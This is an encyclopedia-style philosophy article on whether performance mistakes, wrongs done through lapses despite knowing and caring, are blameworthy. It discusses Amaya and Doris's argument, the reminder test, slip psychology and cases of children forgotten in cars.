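# Performance Mistakes in Morality and Whether They Excuse

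## Blame, excuses and wrongs done without noticing

In moral philosophy, a performance mistake is a wrong that someone does despite knowing better, caring enough and being able to do better. The knowledge, or the intention to act on it, fails to become active when she needs it. For example, someone may know about a guest's food allergy and mean to respect it, but forget about it while cooking.

In the theory of moral responsibility, philosophers disagree about whether people deserve blame for such lapses. Santiago Amaya and John Doris argued in *No Excuses* (2014) that they can. On their view, these mistakes come from no moral defect but have no excuse either, and holding people responsible for them often seems reasonable. Some philosophers suspect that a lapse does reveal a lack of concern, while others think that nobody should be held responsible for something that never crossed their mind.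 A middle position is that a lapse reduces the blame without removing it. Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of a few terms that people use loosely in everyday speech.

### Being worthy of blame

Causing a harm is different from being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but it is doubtful that she is to blame for it. Brink and Nelkin's *The Nature and Significance of Blame* points out that people also properly blame the weather for a closed road. The blame at issue here presupposes a responsible agent whom others can hold to account, and philosophers call this kind of responsibility accountability. Such blame raises questions of fairness because, unlike blaming the weather, it can wrong its target.

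In the accountability sense, a person is blameworthy for a wrong if it is fitting for the people she wronged to resent her, for her to feel guilty, or for someone to demand that she answer for what she did. Blaming someone in this sense goes further than having a low opinion of them. One can think a colleague scatterbrained, and find that tiresome, without holding it against him.

Whether a person is blameworthy is also a different question from whether anyone should blame her. Brink and Nelkin note that blaming can do more harm than good, and that it can be hypocritical when the critic has done the same thing. *What Is an Excuse?* (Kelly 2013) discusses a battered wife who kills her husband. Other people may feel that they have no standing to condemn her because they collectively failed to protect her. Such considerations affect who may blame and when, but they leave the wrongdoer's blameworthiness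 largely unchanged. Blame also need not be expressed. For Brink and Nelkin, its core is an aversive attitude toward someone, based on the judgement that she is blameworthy, and people silently hold this attitude toward those who are far away or dead.

Much of the modern discussion goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson observed how much people care about the attitudes behind what others do to them. If a stranger treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you would normally feel much resentment only if he had acted out of contempt. In Strawson's terms, resentment responds to the quality of a person's will. The idea that blame is a response to bad will has shaped the field since.

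### Justification, excuse and exemption

A person accused of wrongdoing can offer a justification, which is a claim that the act was not wrong in the circumstances. In *The Power of Excuses*, Sliwa imagines a villain who holds a gun to a parent's head and threatens to kill her child unless she compliments his hideous sweater. She tells him it is lovely. The threat makes the lie permissible, so she has nothing to excuse.

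Someone who offers an excuse admits to having done wrong. Sliwa's example is a witness who gives in to police intimidation and gives false testimony that helps convict an innocent person. The threats were serious, but less serious than years in prison, and the witness should have refused. The coercion may still count in the witness's favour. An excuse is a fact about a wrong act that removes or lessens the agent's blameworthiness for it. A story that does neither is not an excuse in this sense, even if people call it one. Sliwa also sets aside cases in which the accused did nothing. If a murderer drugs a woman unconscious, wraps her fingers around a gun and pulls the trigger, she has not killed anyone, and it would be odd to say that she has an excuse for the killing.

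An exemption is a reason for not treating someone as a morally responsible agent at all. Amaya, following Strawson, gives insanity as an example in *Agency and Mistakes*. Young children are another example. Brink and Nelkin suggest that it might be unfair to blame a small child for not breaking up a fight between her siblings. They add that the case of psychopaths might be debatable, if psychopaths cannot respond to good reasons. Exemptions don't apply to performance mistakes, because the people who make them are ordinary, competent adults.

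Some excuses clear a person completely, while others only mitigate, or lessen, her blameworthiness. Kelly compares a thief who is desperate for money to treat a sick child with one who steals for fun, and thinks many people would find the first less blameworthy though both did wrong. Far more ordinary pressures can also mitigate to some degree, and Isserow (2024), in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*, lists a looming deadline, a difficult situation at home and a heated phone conversation. She adds that people are rather bad at detecting such factors when somebody else is the wrongdoer. Criminal courts also allow for mitigation when they settle guilt first and consider the defendant's circumstances at sentencing.

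Philosophers disagree about how excuses work, and this affects whether lapses are excused. Strawson, and R. Jay Wallace after him, took excuses to show that no ill will or disregard lay behind the act. Wallace also argued that moral obligations govern choices, so a person who never made the forbidden choice has not violated an obligation. For this reason, he lists inadvertence among the excuses. On this view, a cook who forgets an allergy would seem to have an excuse, unless some earlier choice of hers was at fault.

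Kelly and Sliwa both object that this conflates judging the act with judging the agent. Kelly points to people who act intentionally and with real disregard for others, such as a parent under emotional strain who yells at her child, or a soldier who shoots a civilian on a superior's orders. These people did wrong, but they may still have a full or partial excuse. Sliwa observes that tiredness and stress can excuse people even though they plausibly don't change anyone's obligations. On this second view, the forgetful cook did something wrong whatever was on her mind, and whether she has an excuse is a separate question.

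### Two platitudes about blame

According to Amaya and Doris, standard philosophical accounts of responsibility accept two platitudes. One is that blame requires a moral defect in the agent: ill will, too little concern for other people, or some other fault in what she values. The other is that an agent is to blame only if she has no excuse.

The first is appealing because, if blame responds to the quality of a person's will, something must be wrong with her will for her to be blameworthy. Murray and Vargas, in *Vigilance and Control*, cite Amaya and Doris for the broader observation that many theories base responsibility on some positive feature of the agent that helps explain what she did, such as a greedy motive or a callous decision.

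Usually either both conditions are met or neither is. Suppose a colleague passes on a damaging rumour, and we then learn that he had excellent evidence for it and every reason to think the listener needed to know. He has an excuse, and the same facts show that he was not malicious. But the conditions are logically separate, and each is supposed to be necessary for blame. If some wrongs had neither an excuse nor a defect behind them, the first platitude alone would rule out blame for them.

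### What a person has to be aware of

Philosophers usually place two conditions on moral responsibility for an action. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom or control. The epistemic condition requires that her state of mind made it proper to hold her accountable, which on the face of it means that she was aware of what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. For John to be to blame, he might have to be aware of four things: what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and his alternatives. Since he thinks he is turning on a light, he seems to have an excuse.

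The excuse may fail if John's ignorance is his own fault, say because he threw away the instruction booklet unread. Philosophers call blame in such cases derivative, because it goes back to the earlier failing. They also disagree about what awareness requires. Michael Zimmerman and several others require a conscious thought at the time of the act. Their opponents think a stored belief can be enough, and cite the example of a babysitter who forgets an infant's dietary restrictions and feeds it something it is allergic to. Barring some excuse, she seems blameworthy, although she was not thinking of the restrictions at the time.

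A demanding reading of these conditions leads to voluntarism. In its common formulation, which Amaya discusses in *Negligence*, people are responsible only for their intentional actions and omissions and the consequences they intended or foresaw. Other versions speak of choice or rational control. Amaya says that all of them require a guilty mind. The culpable agent need not be malicious or even think her act wrong, but she must at least have seen it as having the features that make it wrong. For example, a poisoner who sees nothing wrong with poisoning can still be culpable, because she knows that there is poison in the cup.

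Voluntarism is attractive mainly because it seems fair. Neil Levy, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, argues that it is reasonable to expect people to do only what they can do by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can deliberately guide her reasoning by a consideration she is unaware of. Levy, Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen defend volitionism, a stricter relative of the view. It allows blame only if the person consciously believed the act was wrong when she did it, or if her ignorance results from an earlier act of that kind. They accept that people would then have to revise most of their ordinary judgements of blame.

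### Annie's lunch

Amaya tests voluntarism on a story he adapted from a psychological study by Narina Nuñez and colleagues. Annie invites a friend to Sunday lunch. He accepts and warns her that he is allergic to peanuts, so she decides to make chicken instead of the pesto she had planned. On Sunday she is running late and fries the chicken in leftover peanut oil she finds in the kitchen. Her friend has an allergic reaction shortly after he starts eating.

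Many people would blame Annie on hearing this much. But the story leaves open what was going on in her head, which could have been any of several quite different things.

Suppose first that she remembers the allergy and knows what is in the oil, but is desperate to get lunch on the table. She does not want to hurt her friend and hopes he will be fine. This Annie is reckless because she knowingly risks her friend's health, and a voluntarist can easily blame her for it.

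Now suppose that Annie's roommate mistakenly refilled the olive oil container with peanut oil a few days earlier. Annie could have checked, but she has no reason to suspect the mistake. Her ignorance is blameless, so it excuses her, and the voluntarist agrees again.

The problem arises with what Amaya calls inadvertent negligence, in which a person falls below a standard of care without noticing the risk. Annie has the information she needs, or could easily get it, but does not attend to it. She may forget the allergy when she starts to cook, remember it but fail to connect a peanut allergy with peanut oil, or neglect to check the container even though her roommate has put peanut oil in it several times before. These differences matter to the theory of performance mistakes. Its central case is the first, in which Annie already knows about the allergy and would need only a reminder.

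It is hard to find anything guilty in this last Annie's mind. She had taken the warning seriously enough to change the menu. At the stove she did not think about her friend's safety, so she was not weighing it against her schedule. She intended to fry the chicken in that oil, but it did not occur to her that this would make him ill.

Yet people do seem to hold Annie to account. Amaya grants that the friend might not be angry, but he would probably still think the reaction was her fault and expect her to feel bad about it. Annie would feel guilty and want to earn his forgiveness. Those responses go beyond thinking her absent-minded.

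Experiments support the same conclusion. Amaya cites a 1985 study by T. R. Shultz and K. Wright in which participants judged negligent agents responsible, though less so than people who did wrong voluntarily. In other studies, participants still blamed the agent while accepting that she did not know she was doing wrong, and some blamed her even when no harm followed. Amaya warns against relying too heavily on these studies, because several of the best-known ones described their cases so thinly that participants may have imagined a reckless agent, or gave participants definitions of negligence that included conscious wrongdoing.

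*Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 6,181 participants. Under ordinary circumstances, people who attributed a failure to forgetting were blamed more than they otherwise would have been. Participants tended to think that the failure could and should have been prevented, and this belief statistically accounted for the extra blame. They assigned less blame when the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment that made remembering harder.

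Findings like these describe how people blame, but people may blame unfairly. A voluntarist can reply that the practice is mistaken and that Annie's friend should let the matter go. Anyone who thinks the friend's complaint is legitimate must explain what justifies it. As Amaya says, a guilty mind cannot be the justification, because Annie did not have one at the time.

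## What a performance mistake is

Annie knew about her friend's allergy all along, but this knowledge didn't affect how she cooked. Amaya and Doris describe this kind of failure with a distinction from linguistics.

### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her actual use of it. Performance depends on competence, but also on memory, attention and distraction. A fluent English speaker may begin a long sentence with a plural subject and end it with a singular verb because she has lost track of how it began. We wouldn't conclude that she doesn't know how English verbs work, and she would probably notice the error herself if she heard a recording.

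Chomsky used "competence" to mean a body of knowledge in the speaker that partly explains what she says, not her performance minus the mistakes. Amaya notes that Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance to criticise behaviourist accounts of language. If competence is underlying knowledge, a single error is weak evidence about it. The kind of error and the speaker's ability to recognise it are stronger evidence.

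According to Amaya, the distinction applies wherever people have to use knowledge under time pressure and with limited mental resources, and morality is one such area. Some people act negligently because they don't know something they should have known. For example, they may not realise that a certain obligation applies to them, and in that respect their moral competence is faulty. Other people know better but fail to bring what they know to mind, so their competence is intact but they don't exercise it.

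Amaya thinks the difference matters morally. It seems unfair to hold someone to a standard she was not competent to meet. But if her competence was intact, we can judge her by her own standards. Annie herself knew enough to use a different oil, so we don't need to work out what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

The analogy with language is imperfect because someone can speak flawless English without caring about English, whereas moral competence includes concern for other people as well as knowledge and ability. Classifying Annie's lapse as a performance mistake therefore requires showing that she cared enough about her friend's health, which is harder than showing that she knew about his allergy.

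### Actions that fail

A mistake also has to be something the agent did, not something that happened to her. Amaya explains this with two kinds of standard. Behaviour must meet constitutive standards to be an exercise of agency at all. Most theorists tie these to rationality, holding that an action has to be a somewhat reasonable response to the circumstances, though not necessarily the best one. An action must meet standards of success to go well as an action. Amaya suggests that it should at least satisfy the intention behind it.

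Behaviour can meet either kind of standard without meeting the other. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who forms the intention to let his falling partner go. The thought makes him so nervous that he loosens his grip by accident. The result matches his intention, but most theorists would deny that he acted. When someone makes a mistake, they do act, but the result doesn't match their intention. Suppose you drive to your old address shortly after moving house. You steer, choose a lane and take the exit for the old place, all in order to get home. This is plainly an action, and a fairly reasonable one, but it takes you to the wrong house.

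People who deny having made a mistake tend to say either "I did mean to do that", to deny that the action failed, or "It was an accident", to deny that it was an exercise of agency. Annie can't truthfully say either, because she did not mean to make her friend ill and she put the oil in the pan herself.

Philosophers of action have mostly discussed mistakes that begin in the agent's attitudes. One of Davidson's examples is a man who boards a plane to London, Ontario, believing it is going to London, England. His action goes wrong because his belief is wrong. In weakness of will, a person's intentions or desires conflict with her judgement about what to do. Amaya defines performance mistakes, by contrast, as mistakes people make in translating their beliefs, desires and intentions into action. People can make them even when nothing is wrong with those attitudes or how they fit together.

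### The missed milkshake

Amaya's main illustration starts from a passage by Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his theory of planning. Bratman imagines forming an intention in the morning to have a milkshake at lunch. If he still has the intention at lunchtime and nothing unexpected has happened, he writes, he will normally just order the milkshake without weighing the pros and cons again, because an intention controls conduct rather than merely influencing it. Amaya replies that this is literally false, since someone can keep an intention all morning and still fail to act on it at noon. He describes two ways this can happen.

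In one version, you see a combo on the menu that includes a soda and looks like a good deal. You order it without thinking of the milkshake. You have not changed your mind about the milkshake, since that would require thinking about it. The combo would have been a sensible choice if you had made no other plan.

In the other version, you leave the office planning to go to a burger place, but you are thinking about a paper you are writing and walk to the salad bar where you normally have lunch. You realise only after eating that you never had the milkshake. At the menu, you made a fresh decision that left out one relevant consideration, whereas on the way to the salad bar you hardly decided anything, because habit took over while your attention was elsewhere.

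Annie's lunch could go wrong in either of these ways. She might look for something to fry with, see the leftover peanut oil and think it sensible to use it up, without recalling the allergy. Or she might always fry chicken in peanut oil, and reach for the bottle while worrying about the time.

There is nothing wrong with liking a bargain or having a regular lunch place. Amaya concludes that the ability to form intentions and plans only makes someone a good planner. To be an agent, a person must also bring those plans to mind while doing other things, amid distractions. People can do this well or badly, so it is a separate source of mistakes.

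Amaya calls both milkshake stories slips, but in *Out of Habit* he reserves the word for cases in which someone carries out an intention incorrectly, rather than letting the moment for acting pass. In that narrower sense, someone who means to phone her mother and forgets has not slipped, although she has still made a performance mistake. The distinction seems to matter little for blame, since the person has the knowledge and the intention in both cases.

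### How slips happen

Psychologists classified such errors well before most philosophers took an interest in them. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as the error that occurs when a person does something she did not intend. He explained slips with a theory of schemas, which are stored patterns for familiar sequences of action. For example, an intention to make tea activates a parent schema for tea-making, which activates child schemas for steps such as filling the kettle. Several schemas can be active at once, each with its own level of activation and triggering conditions.

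Norman sorted slips by the point at which this process goes wrong. Sometimes the person forms the intention badly, for instance by leaving it too vague to rule out a similar action. Sometimes a schema gains or loses activation when it shouldn't, or runs at the wrong moment, as when a speaker swaps the first sounds of two words. Both milkshake stories involve faulty activation. The forgotten milkshake resembles the error that *Classifying #errordiary*, a worksheet for sorting everyday errors, lists as loss of activation. The walk to the salad bar is a capture error, in which a well-learned routine starts automatically and overrides the person's current intention.

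The psychologist James Reason collected many such errors, including one of his own. As JoHo's *What are absent-minded errors?* retells it, he was making tea when his cat began meowing, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. The mistake was silly but not random. Both tasks were routines he could carry out without much attention, the teapot and the cat's bowl were both containers, and the unusual meowing drew his attention at the wrong moment.

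Every lapse does not seem to come from a hardship, such as exhaustion, that excuses it. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason writes that fatigue, fear, heat and noise make errors more likely but are neither necessary nor sufficient for them, so even a calm and rested cook can slip. He adds that the situation is at least as important as the person's state of mind in triggering an error.

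Slips also follow regular patterns. Amaya, in *The Argument from Slips*, cites diary studies in which people who slipped out of a new routine usually fell back on an old habit. Speakers who mistakenly substitute one word for another use a word of the same grammatical category, typically one with a related meaning. You are more likely to call your partner by your child's name than by the president's. Amaya takes this as evidence against philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who dismissed slips as malfunctions or the results of bad design. In his doctoral dissertation, *Slips* (2012), he described them as a drawback of being able to act without much thought. Habits leave attention free for other things and usually give good results, but they go wrong when circumstances have changed and the person does not notice in time.

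Amaya's most detailed example of a slip is a police shooting. On 1 January 2009, the officer Johannes Mehserle shot Oscar Grant dead on a station platform in Oakland, California, after warning Grant that he would use his taser. Prosecutors argued that Mehserle had fired intentionally, pointing out that the two weapons felt different and that he wore them on opposite sides of his belt. His lawyers replied that he had practised with his gun for many hours and with a taser for only a few, so he had automatically followed the more familiar routine. The court convicted him of manslaughter and sentenced him to two years in prison.

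Amaya treats the shooting as a slip, based on the court record. Mehserle stepped back from Grant before firing, which makes sense if he meant to use a taser, because tasers do not work at very close range. He also pulled the trigger only once, whereas police officers train to fire a gun two or three times. Amaya grants that Mehserle's actual state of mind may have been different. He also thinks the officers had probably already made other mistakes, perhaps out of racial prejudice, in trying to arrest Grant at all. He insists that calling the shooting a slip neither excuses it nor makes it less grave.

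Such catastrophes are rare, but lapses are common. In *Individual differences in frequency and impact of daily memory lapses*, 2,018 people aged 25 to 91 kept diaries for eight days and reported memory lapses on about 40% of those days. They were more likely to forget something they had learned than something they had planned to do. In *Daily Memory Issues*, Hartung and Hueluer (2024) questioned 325 younger adults three times a day for ten days. Lapses were more likely when participants were mentally busier or in a worse mood. How often participants reported lapses was unrelated to their working memory, so lapses do not seem to be simply a sign of a weak memory.

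The numbers depend on the method. Laughland and Kvavilashvili extended the recording period to 28 days in *How long should a diary be kept?*, and participants recorded surprisingly few errors. In a seven-day study, *Everyday memory failures across adulthood*, all but six participants thought that keeping a diary had reduced their errors or made no difference. Diaries may therefore undercount errors, especially since people can't record lapses they don't notice. They also cover memory failures of every kind, most of them presumably harmless, so they don't measure how often people do wrong through performance mistakes. But they are evidence against the view of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who recognised mistakes in performance but dismissed them as a rare exception.

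### The reminder test

Observers often cannot tell from an act alone whether the person forgot something, never knew it or didn't care. To separate forgetting from not knowing, Amaya proposes asking what would have made the person see that she was doing wrong. In some cases, she would have needed new information, for example about an obligation that applied to her, a consequence she had not foreseen, or the moral significance of that consequence. In other cases, a reminder would have been enough, because she already had the relevant beliefs but they were not available to her at the time.

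Amaya doesn't name this procedure, but "reminder test" is a convenient label. A failure passes the test if just reminding the agent of something they already knew would have prevented it. Annie's failure with the lunch passes if someone could have prevented it by saying "Remember his allergy".

The reminder has to come at the moment of action. Advance warnings often do little good, as Mehserle's training showed. His instructors had warned the officers that they might confuse their guns with their tasers, but did not let them wear their guns during taser practice, so the officers never practised choosing between the two. Officers also received one of two belt layouts at random at the start of each shift, which kept them from forming a new habit. A reminder at the right moment, by contrast, usually works at once. Amaya says that slips have a "quick and easy cure", and he contrasts them with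 the Stroop task, in which people have to name the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour. Participants still slow down or make mistakes even though they know what they are supposed to do.

The test separates performance mistakes from ignorance fairly easily. The man on the plane to Ontario believed he was flying to England, and reminding him of his beliefs would not have made him get off. A reminder would not have helped Annie either, because she needed someone to tell her about her roommate's mix-up with the oils.

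Weakness of will is different because the person already has the relevant consideration in mind. In one of Amaya's examples, a Honolulu police officer used a taser on a suspect for 30 seconds straight, although the rule was to stop after five. If he did so because he was angry and failed to restrain himself, he did not need a reminder of the rule. Reckless Annie, who remembers the allergy and takes the risk anyway, does not need a reminder either.

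However, reminders sometimes help weak-willed people too. A man who is about to break his resolution to stop drinking may put the bottle down when his wife mentions the resolution, even though he was thinking about it the whole time. Her remark strengthens his resolve without bringing anything new to mind. So a lapse is a performance mistake only if a reminder would have worked and the agent was not already thinking of what the reminder would mention.

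Accidents fail the test for another reason. Suppose a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van. If nothing she knew could have warned her, there was nothing to remind her of. The test also excludes lack of ability. Someone who freezes in front of a crowd may know her sentence is going wrong and still be unable to fix it. By contrast, once you notice you have called your partner by your child's name, you can easily correct yourself.

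Even with these refinements, the test shows only that the agent had the knowledge, not that she cared. Amaya tells the story of Randy, whose wife asks him to buy groceries for a party on his way home. He plans to stop at the store, gets lost in thoughts about work and drives straight home. Perhaps the party was a low priority for him, or perhaps he cared about it as much as anyone would and drove the familiar route out of habit. Either way, a call from his wife as he approached the store would probably have made him stop. Passing the test is therefore necessary for a performance mistake but not sufficient. Attributionists, who hold that people are blameworthy for what expresses their values, will say that many lapses are not performance mistakes because the agent did not care enough.

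### Freud and Sorensen on hidden motives

If there were a motive behind every slip, there might be no performance mistakes, since the fault would lie in the agent's attitudes. Sigmund Freud took roughly this view in the early twentieth century. He thought slips came from motives that people found emotionally threatening and kept out of awareness, and he complained about people who explained slips as glitches in the brain. The idea has some intuitive appeal because a slip often looks like a competent performance of something else. As Amaya points out, driving to your old house would have been a success if you had meant to fetch something you left there, so you might wonder whether some part of you wanted to go back.

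Roy Sorensen developed a version without repression. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slower, reflective thinking. Sorensen uses this distinction to separate shallow attitudes from deep ones. On his account, shallow beliefs and desires cause slips and make sense of them, although these attitudes conflict with what the person thinks on reflection. You might have walked to the salad bar because of a shallow desire for salad.

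Amaya grants that such a desire is possible but thinks the habit is a better explanation. We know you had the habit because you went there for lunch almost every day. Habits tend to take over when people are thinking about something else, as you were, and the habit also explains why your mistake was so ordinary. But we would be making up the desire for salad to explain this one lunch. Critics of Freud, notably Adolf Grünbaum, made a similar complaint about repressed motives, which often appear nowhere else in the person's life.

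In *Out of Habit*, Amaya gives a parallel argument against explaining slips by false beliefs. A belief combines with a person's other beliefs and affects many kinds of behaviour. Suppose Mehserle had believed, even for a moment, that his taser was in the right holster. Because he also knew that he carried his taser and gun on opposite sides, he would have reached for the left holster if he had then decided to shoot Grant. Amaya finds this unlikely, because people who slip fall back on what they have rehearsed and seldom do anything new. He calls slips "island mistakes" because they usually occur without any wider confusion. People who slip also tend to recognise the error immediately, whereas people with a false belief often try to defend it.

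Sorensen offers the Moses illusion as a counterexample. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. Sorensen argues that some such slips can affect later behaviour in varied ways, as beliefs do. Amaya accepts this, but says it happens because someone who does not correct a slip may then form a matching belief.

Amaya's reply leaves open that hidden motives cause some slips. A Freudian could say that these motives leave few traces because people repress them. But we would also expect few traces if there were no motive, and habit has the advantage of letting us predict which wrong thing the person will do. The reply is strong against the claim that slips in general have hidden motives, but weaker against the claim that a particular slip does. If a man forgets his brother's birthday every year and never anyone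 else's, resentment might explain the pattern well.

### Cases the test leaves unclear

The result of the reminder test is unclear when Annie remembers her friend's allergy but never connects it with the peanut oil in her hand. She might seem to need only a pointer, since she has both facts. But she has never concluded that the oil will make her friend ill, so in a sense she would be learning something. Amaya treats this as a mistake about the truth of her beliefs, unlike the version in which she forgets the allergy.

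He says that people whose beliefs conflict may need someone to explain the conflict to them, whereas a person who slips sees it as soon as she pays attention. By that standard, how we classify Annie's lapse depends on how she would have reacted if her friend had read the label aloud. If she would have gasped and turned off the stove, her lapse was close to ordinary forgetting, but if she would have replied that it was only oil, there was something she didn't know. In cases like this, often nobody will be able to find out how the person would have reacted.

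In other cases, the answer depends on how we describe what the person overlooked. Amaya discusses John, who is about to bathe his two-year-old daughter when the phone rings in the next room. He tells her to stand near the tub and goes to answer it, and when he comes back she has drowned. Two descriptions of his decision are true. In the first, John failed to foresee that she might climb in, so he lacked a belief about the risk and might have needed new information. In the second, which Amaya prefers, he overlooked the well-known rule against leaving a small child alone next to a full bath. If he knew the rule, a reminder would have been enough.

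Sometimes it is unclear whether the person has the belief that a reminder is supposed to bring to mind. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel considers people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they weren't. He argues that it is not quite right to say either that such a person believes in equality or that she doesn't. Suppose a teacher like this underrates a pupil's essay, then raises the mark after a colleague brings up her stated view. If Schwitzgebel is right, there may be no fact about whether the colleague reminded her of something she believed. Her mistake also differs from a typical slip because she will probably repeat it with the next essay.

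## The argument that blame needs neither a moral defect nor a prior choice

Amaya and Doris challenge the claim that blame always requires a moral defect in the person blamed. A single clear case of a competent and caring person who is to blame for a lapse would refute that claim, so their argument can succeed even if other lapses are hard to classify.

### The steps of the argument

In the abstract of *No Excuses*, Amaya and Doris claim that people sometimes violate moral norms because of performance mistakes, and that it often appears reasonable to hold them responsible for this. They also claim that we can't trace these mistakes to the people's moral qualities or to the presence of an excuse.

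Strictly speaking, these claims contradict only the platitude about moral defects, since someone who is to blame and has no excuse fits the platitude about excuses. Amaya and Doris need to rule out excuses because of how Strawson and Wallace understood them. If an excuse is whatever shows that no ill will or disregard lay behind an act, then Annie's good will is itself her excuse, and nobody could lack both a defect and an excuse. Amaya and Doris therefore have to treat having a moral defect and lacking an excuse as separate conditions. On a theory that requires both for blame, Annie is then not to blame, even though she has no excuse.

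The least controversial claim is that lapses can violate moral norms. It is natural to think Annie owed it to her friend not to feed him peanut oil, whatever else she had on her mind, though Wallace would deny that people can violate a moral norm without choosing to do what morality forbids.

Amaya and Doris hedge the claim about responsibility twice, with "often" and "appears". Appearances can mislead, so it matters how much weight our reactions deserve. In his later chapter on negligence, Amaya gives them some weight unless we find an independent reason to distrust them. Neil Levy and Matthew Talbert think we have such a reason, because people see a bad outcome and wrongly infer a bad motive. Amaya accepts that people misjudge particular cases, for example by overestimating how foreseeable an accident was once they know it happened. But he thinks such errors don't show that blaming people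 for negligence is always a mistake.

Amaya argues that a lapse need not involve a moral defect, because the strength of a motive is distinct from its power to influence conduct at a given moment. A strong concern can fail to affect what someone does if it doesn't come to mind, so a single failure to act on a concern is poor evidence that the concern was weak. Attributionists doubt that this explains as many lapses as Amaya thinks.

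The hardest step is to show that Annie has no excuse. Nobody threatened her or misled her about the oil, and she was able to cook something else. But she wasn't thinking of the allergy, and a voluntarist counts that as an excuse. An excuse is by definition something that removes or lessens blameworthiness, so saying that Annie has none assumes that her unawareness does neither, which is the point in dispute. The argument therefore needs some reason, apart from our reactions, to think that blaming her would be fair. Amaya and Doris offer one, but it is easier to assess alongside their main example.

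### The child in the back seat

In the example, a parent is supposed to drop a child off at day care on the way to work. Minutes later, the parent drives past the freeway exit for the day care and heads straight for the office. The child is quiet, because children tend to fall asleep in a moving car. In the real cases behind the example, the parent goes to work and the child dies after spending the day in a hot car.

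The example helps Amaya and Doris because it is hard to believe that an ordinary parent cares too little about whether a child lives. It is much easier to suspect that Annie cared too little about her friend, or that Randy cared too little about his wife's party. If people can forget even when a child's life is at stake, a lapse doesn't have to come from a lack of concern.

Many people find it hard to accept that a parent could forget a child. In August 2003, a reporter from the *Los Angeles Times* phoned the memory researcher Nelson Cowan about a professor at the University of California, Irvine, who had driven to work and forgotten his ten-month-old son in the car. The boy had died. The reporter asked whether a responsible, loving parent could make this mistake, or whether the claim of forgetting had to be an excuse.

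The psychologist David Diamond argues in *When a child dies of heatstroke* that loving and attentive parents do make this mistake. He classifies it as a failure of prospective memory, which people use to carry out a plan at the right time. People seldom keep a plan in mind continuously until they need it. A driver who means to visit a pharmacy usually stops thinking about it for a while, until something such as the time of day or a sneeze reminds them.

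Diamond explains the failure as a competition between two systems in the brain. The frontal and parietal cortex form and maintain the plan to stop at the day care, while the hippocampus stores the information that the child is in the car today. The basal ganglia, older structures deep in the brain, run well-practised routines such as the drive to the office. Brain-imaging studies have found that the basal ganglia can become active while activity in the hippocampus falls, and stress strengthens this effect. If the routine takes over and nothing prompts the driver to think of the child, the driver forgets the plan to stop. In experiments, even mild distractions disrupted people's memory of a plan in less than a minute.

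Habit explains why a parent misses the exit, but not why the parent fails to notice for a whole day. Diamond thinks the parent assumes the drop-off took place and stores this assumption as a memory. He compares this to an experiment in which people study a list of words such as "nurse", "hospital" and "surgery". Many later remember, with great confidence, that the list included "doctor", although it didn't, and such false memories can last overnight.

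Diamond's main case is that of Lyn Balfour, who forgot her nine-month-old son Bryce on 30 March 2007. Her husband's car was unavailable that morning, so she drove him to work with Bryce in the car. Her husband had put a new car seat in Bryce's usual place and moved Bryce to a seat behind the driver, where she couldn't easily see him. The bag she normally kept on the front passenger seat when she took Bryce to day care was on the floor in the back. She had slept very little. After she dropped off her husband, she received two urgent phone calls, one from a relative who needed help and one about a problem at work. She dealt with them and drove on to her office. During the day, she often looked at a photo of Bryce on her desk, sure that she had left him with his carer.

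Diamond thinks a single factor can be enough to cause a lapse like Balfour's, for instance a familiar drive that only sometimes includes the day care. Amaya and Doris can therefore base their argument on cases in which nothing unusual happened to the parent, even if Balfour was under unusual pressure that excuses her in the way exhaustion might.

Diamond offers his account of the brain as a hypothesis. No one measured these parents' brain activity as they drove, and some of the evidence that the two systems compete comes from rodents. But the moral argument requires only that a habit can override a plan in someone who still has the plan and cares about it, and ordinary slips already give us good reason to believe that.

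Diamond also stresses that these failures occur in normal, healthy brains. This supports Amaya and Doris's view that the parents are competent adults. But healthy brains also produce callous and reckless acts, so the fact that a lapse occurred in one doesn't by itself show that nobody is to blame.

### Deaths and verdicts

Amaya reports about 30 toddler deaths each summer in the United States, citing sources from 2009 and 2013. Diamond, writing in 2019, reports more than 400 forgotten children over 20 years in the United States and other countries, or about 20 a year. The deaths became more frequent in the 1990s, when drivers had to move small children to the back seat to protect them from airbags.

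The lapse is far more common than the deaths. Diamond cites a survey in which about a quarter of parents of young children said they had at some point lost awareness of a child in the car during a drive. Usually something prevents harm. A passenger may mention the child, the child may make a noise, a passer-by may call the police, or the weather may be cool. None of this is reliable, and Diamond has testified as an expert witness in three cases where a passenger also forgot the child.

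Luck therefore largely determines which of these parents lose a child. A parent who hears a cough from the back seat while parking may have had the same knowledge, concern and lapse up to that point as one who hears nothing. This suggests that we shouldn't treat the death itself as evidence of a worse character. It doesn't prove that the two are equally blameworthy, since only one has a death to answer for.

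The law has no settled response. According to Amaya, prosecutors never charge some of these parents, while sentences for others range from a year's probation to 15 years in prison. Public reactions also vary, from anger to compassion. Amaya suggests that people who blame the parents may think the parents didn't care enough, and that people who don't may think the parents have already suffered enough, but he says there isn't enough evidence to confirm either explanation. The parents' suffering would be a reason not to punish or reproach them, but it wouldn't settle whether they are blameworthy.

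Opinions can diverge widely even about one person, as they did in Balfour's case. Prosecutors first charged her with felony child neglect and second-degree murder, then reduced the charge to involuntary manslaughter, which carried up to ten years in prison. She was acquitted of all charges in January 2008. In Texas, a court convicted Wakesha Ives of criminal negligence after she forgot her child in her car, but an appeals court reversed the conviction because it found no evidence of "some serious blameworthiness".

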